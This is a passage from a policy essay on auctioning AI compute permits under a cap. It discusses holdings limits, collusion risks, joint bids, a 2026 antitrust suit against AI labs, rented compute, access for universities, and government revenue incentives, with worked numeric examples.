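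A stricter limit can backfire. At 25 percent, A, B and C could each bid for at most 25 permits, and D wants only 20. Together they would bid for 95 of the 100 permits, so nobody would have to outbid anyone and the price would fall to the reserve. The Dutch and Swiss auctions had the same problem. Some carbon markets limit each buyer to 25 percent of a sale without trouble, but they have dozens of bidders. With four or five laboratories, the limit has to be loose enough that they can together bid for far more permits than the government is selling.

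Cramton and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which the auctioneer accepts the most valuable combination of bids that keeps the sum of the squared percentage shares below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3,000, these four laboratories would get the same permits as under the 40 percent limit. That ceiling would also let one company hold slightly more than 40 percent if the others had similar shares. But a losing bidder would find it harder to check why it had lost.

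### Which spectrum problems would return

| Problem | Is the cause present? | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bidders | Yes, if the cap covers only frontier training | Small permits, a reserve price, a right to cancel |
| Collusion | Yes, because a few companies would meet at every sale | Sealed bids, secret demands, no joint bids by large laboratories |
| Overpayment | Yes, because bidders share forecasts and must guess the future cap | One-year permits, a published schedule for the cap |
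| Debt and default | Yes, because several bidders have large fixed commitments | Full payment in advance, automatic expiry |
| Concentration | Yes, because rivals may gain from one another's shortage | A holdings limit that counts rented compute |

An auction among AI laboratories might attract too few bidders. A newcomer that couldn't win a whole 3G licence usually won nothing, but a small laboratory can buy ten permits and come back for more, which should make entry easier if registration is cheap. It would still need chips, and under an installation cap the owners of existing chips might be its competitors. A reserve price protects revenue if newcomers don't come. A government should also keep the right to cancel the auction, as Britain did and Switzerland did not.

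However, a high reserve can conflict with a holdings limit. In the example, a reserve of 7 would be a sensible way to stop A from lowering the price, but with the 40 percent limit also in force, that reserve would exclude D, which will pay only 6.5. Ten permits would go unsold, and the government would receive 630. Officials would therefore have to set the two rules together.

AI laboratories could overpay, as phone companies did in 2000, because they would have to guess both the future cap and how much customers will pay for AI. Like the phone companies, they could extrapolate from recent growth. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. If every bidder wrongly assumes that such growth will continue, no auction format will prevent overpayment.

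Short permits limit the damage. At the $4,000 per chip-year in the earlier example, OpenAI would have paid about $7 billion for a year's permits for the compute it had at the end of 2025. That is about 40 percent of its compute budget for that year, but it could have bid less the next year. Five-year permits at the same rate would have cost about $35 billion at once. Plan A's permits carry more of this risk because they cover building a chip rather than running it for a year.

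**Debt and default.** The phone companies financed 20-year licences with one-year loans. AI companies with 30-year data-centre leases and one-year permits would have the opposite mismatch. A company that failed to win permits would still owe rent on an idle building, so it might bid almost everything its chips could earn. Selling some permits a few years ahead would reduce that pressure.

Full payment in advance and automatic expiry would prevent a repeat of NextWave, but they wouldn't stop companies from borrowing elsewhere. Cloud companies and chipmakers may lend laboratories the money for permits, as Nokia lent money to its customers. If a lender could take over the permits after a default, the regulator should count those permits towards the lender's limit from the start.

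### Joint bids and the September lawsuit

In the example sale, suppose A and B agree to bid as one company and ask for only 40 permits between them. C and D want 60 in total, so no bid loses and the price falls to the reserve. If the reserve is zero, the government receives nothing, and A and B gain 400 together, compared with 220 if they had bid separately. They use the 40 permits for A's most urgent work and can try to buy more from C afterwards.

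A reserve price of 6 removes the gain from the agreement, because A and B can then earn at most 220 together, the same as they would have earned separately. The government doesn't need to detect the agreement, but it must estimate the value of a permit fairly well.

Laboratories could keep demand low without a formal agreement, because they would meet at every sale and could learn from experience who had held back. Frequent auctions would also let a company retaliate sooner. Google and SpaceX could retaliate outside the auction too, by offering Anthropic worse terms for renting chips. The government should therefore announce only the price and the total sold, and keep bidders' names and quantities secret for some time after each sale. That conflicts with Larsen and Dean's proposal that laboratories publish audited figures for how they use their compute. The government could let auditors see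 the figures at once but delay publication until the figures no longer help a rival predict the next bid.

The law on agreements between laboratories is unsettled. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), much of the case concerns 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also point to the open letter that AI employees signed in July, which mentioned the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

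According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object only to rivals agreeing among themselves. By that standard, a cap set by law and a sale in which each company bids alone should be acceptable. If two large laboratories agreed on how many permits to buy, they would be doing what the plaintiffs complain of, without safety as a justification. Secret agreements between bidders are already a crime in the United States.

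Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The case for a waiver is reasonable, but it would be risky before an auction, because a laboratory that tells its rivals it will delay a large training run by six months also reveals that it needs fewer permits. A waiver should therefore exclude plans for compute, and during a sale the companies could pass urgent safety information through a government office instead of talking directly.

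A complete ban on joint bids would go too far. Two small laboratories might together afford a training run that neither could afford alone, and several universities might want to share permits. The rules could allow joint bids from groups whose combined share stays below, say, 10 percent. Members would have to register as a group months before the auction, so that bidders couldn't merge in the final week, as they did in Switzerland.

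### Counting rented compute

A 40 percent limit wouldn't have affected any laboratory in December 2025, since OpenAI, the largest, had about 28 percent of the five laboratories' compute. But the regulator would have to decide which laboratories to count as one company. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 45 percent, which is over the limit. Google supplies Anthropic's chips and owns part of it, which is a reason to count them together even though they compete.

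Renting makes a simple limit on permit holdings easy to avoid. OpenAI could hold 40 percent of the permits and rent more chips that Microsoft runs under its own permits. Cramton and colleagues describe the same loophole in telecoms, where the winner of a reserved licence can sell its entire capacity to an incumbent under a wholesale contract without transferring the licence. The problem would be much larger in AI, because renting out capacity is the normal business of half the industry.

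The regulator could count a permit towards the limits of both the company that holds it and the company that uses the compute. If OpenAI rented chips from Microsoft, those chips would count towards both companies' limits. This would be strict for cloud companies, which may rent to hundreds of small customers and have no influence over what those customers do. A fairer rule might count rented chips only towards the user's limit, unless the owner also runs a laboratory or can cut the user off at short notice. Under either rule, the limit would have to apply throughout the year, because companies could trade permits after the auction.

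The regulator should also prevent companies from leaving permits idle. When A takes permits from C and uses them, the total amount of computing stays the same, and customers may still get as much AI service as before. If A leaves them unused, the total falls and A can charge more for the AI service it sells. A rule that unused permits go back on sale after a few weeks would stop this, but A could still buy permits to keep C from training a better model.

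### When losers care who wins

Unlike a losing bidder in an ordinary auction, a laboratory can end up worse off than before if a rival wins enough compute to take its customers. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), by Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti, analyses sales of this kind. A country has good reason to care whether a weapon goes to its enemy, to a friendly country or to nobody. When the paper was published, Ukraine had recently agreed to give up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, in return for aid and security assurances from countries that wanted to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands.

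Suppose a government auctions one block of permits and two laboratories, X and Y, want it. X would earn 60 from using the block and Y would earn 50. X would also lose 90 of its existing profit if Y got the block, and Y would lose 80 if X got it. X would therefore pay up to 150 and Y up to 130, so X wins an ascending auction at about 130. X pays more than twice what it will earn from the permits and ends up 70 worse off than before the sale, but it would have been 90 worse off if Y had won.

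The seller can make more money by not selling the block of permits. It tells each laboratory that the block will go to its rival if that laboratory refuses to pay. X will pay up to 90 to avoid that and Y up to 80, so the seller collects 170 and keeps the permits.

This example illustrates the paper's three main results. A bidder that stays away can still be hurt, because the seller's actions still affect it. The seller can also collect money from companies that receive nothing. The seller earns most by keeping the item when the harm to losers is large compared with the item's value to the winner. Here, Y would pay 80 to keep the permits from X, but X would earn only 60 by using them.

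Laboratories fit the first part of this theory fairly well. Anthropic would be hurt more by a sale to OpenAI than by a sale to a hospital. Growiec and colleagues expect one developer to take most of the AI market, because a developer can copy a model onto as many chips as it can get. The evidence so far is less clear. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, but OpenAI's revenue still tripled in a year. When a market grows that fast, one company can gain a lot without taking much from another. A cap would make the rivalry more direct, since a laboratory could then get more compute only if someone else had less.

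Permits are also divisible, while the theory concerns a single object. Losing ten permits out of a million wouldn't ruin a laboratory, so the harm is likely to be serious only when one laboratory gets far ahead. This is another reason to limit each laboratory's holdings rather than worry about every sale between rivals.

The result about not selling is relevant to AI because the July letter's signatories suggested that competition prevented laboratories from slowing down alone. A laboratory in that position might prefer that nobody got the last 20 permits, even if it would bid hard to keep them from a rival. Several laboratories might therefore support a tighter cap, and a government could collect money from them for leaving permits unissued. Customers would be left with scarcer AI, even though the arrangement would look like generosity from the industry. It might still be worthwhile if it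 made everyone safer.

An auction of AI compute most resembles a sale of weapons in the harm it could do to people outside the auction. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most victims of such an attack would not have been bidders, so no bid would include their losses. In the theory, the seller can charge anyone the sale would harm. A government can't demand payment from 345 million citizens in return for not selling, and it is supposed to act for them anyway.

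The seller could refuse to sell to laboratories that fail a safety test, however much they offer. Christoph's risk multiplier is a milder rule that suits small differences in risk, but it is a poor defence against a company that could cause a catastrophe, because a rich enough bidder would pay the extra. The drawback of a safety test is that excluding one laboratory out of five leaves the other four with less competition.

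### Universities and other public users

Bornstein and Bedi argue that the cost of compute has already pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins of AI research. A cap would make this worse. In the earlier example, a chip costs $6,000 a year to own, and scarcity under the cap lets its owner charge $10,000. A university with a $1 million grant could then pay for 100 chips for a year, down from about 167 without the cap.

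Giving companies free permits wouldn't help the university, because compute would be just as scarce and a cloud company could still charge $10,000.

A university may deserve more compute than it can afford, because much of the value of its research goes to people who will never pay for it. The simplest solution is to reserve some permits for public research. Suppose the government reserves 5 of the 100 permits in the sale with a 40 percent limit. The price stays at 6.5, and revenue falls from 650 to 617.5. But D, the smallest laboratory, gets 5 permits instead of 10 and bears the whole loss, unless the government also tightens the limit on the largest laboratory.

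If universities could resell their reserved permits, some would sell them to AI laboratories, as dentists sold their lottery licences to phone companies. Banning resale would prevent this, but permits might go unused when a project finished early. The government could instead give universities money from the auction and let them bid. Universities could then choose between compute, staff and equipment, but a jump in the permit price would reduce the compute they could buy. A grant that rises and falls with that price would protect them.

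Exempting small users would be easier to administer. But a laboratory could split its work among many small accounts, and the exemption would loosen the cap by an amount unknown in advance. The regulator would need to deduct an estimate of exempt use from the total before selling permits.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a minimum share of compute for published safety research. A government could attach that condition to every permit, which would serve the public without giving it permits of its own. Bidders would pay less for these permits, as phone companies did for licences with coverage duties. Universities would benefit from the results, though the laboratories would still choose what to study.

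### A treasury that earns money from the cap

Governments had a reason to sell less spectrum, because scarcity raised the price. With compute, they might be tempted to sell more. If the government issued 120 permits instead of 100 in the first version of the example sale, D would win 20 and the price would fall to 6, but revenue would rise from 650 to 720. Whether selling more permits raises revenue depends on how far the price falls. If doubling the number of permits cut the price by 30 percent, revenue would rise by 40 percent, but if it cut the price by 60 percent, revenue would fall by 20 percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to what would happen with AI compute, and the answer may change from year to year.

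A government that sold permits to install chips would have a stronger reason to let the cap grow than one that sold permits to use them. Suppose the cap has been growing fourfold a year, as in Plan A, and the government then learns of a danger serious enough to stop growth. It could sell installation permits only to replace worn-out chips, and there would be few of those because most chips would be new. Permit revenue and the dividend would almost disappear in the year the government most needed public support. Permits to use chips would avoid this, because companies would pay for the whole stock every year, whether or not it was growing.

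The dividend makes the problem political as well as financial. Under Plan A, a family of four would receive $180,000 in 2032, or $45,000 each. The family might reasonably oppose any policy that threatened the payment, and most families would find the payment much easier to see than the risk. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. If they succeeded, the public would have less interest in looser caps, but only because it would receive less money.

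About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a loose American cap could undo restraint almost everywhere else.

The body that sets the cap should not depend on auction revenue for its budget. Christoph's plan to pay for audits with auction money has the drawback of creating that dependence. The law could also forbid the body from considering revenue when it sets the cap, just as the 1993 law forbade the FCC from considering revenue when deciding how to use a band. This rule offers limited protection, since Congress still wrote auctions into one budget law after another. If the dividend came from a fund and was based on average revenue over several years, the government could tighten the cap without immediately cutting people's incomes.

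An international agreement would add outside pressure, because other countries would check the total. But China's government would also earn money from its permits. If both governments wanted more revenue, they could agree to raise their caps together without violating the agreement.
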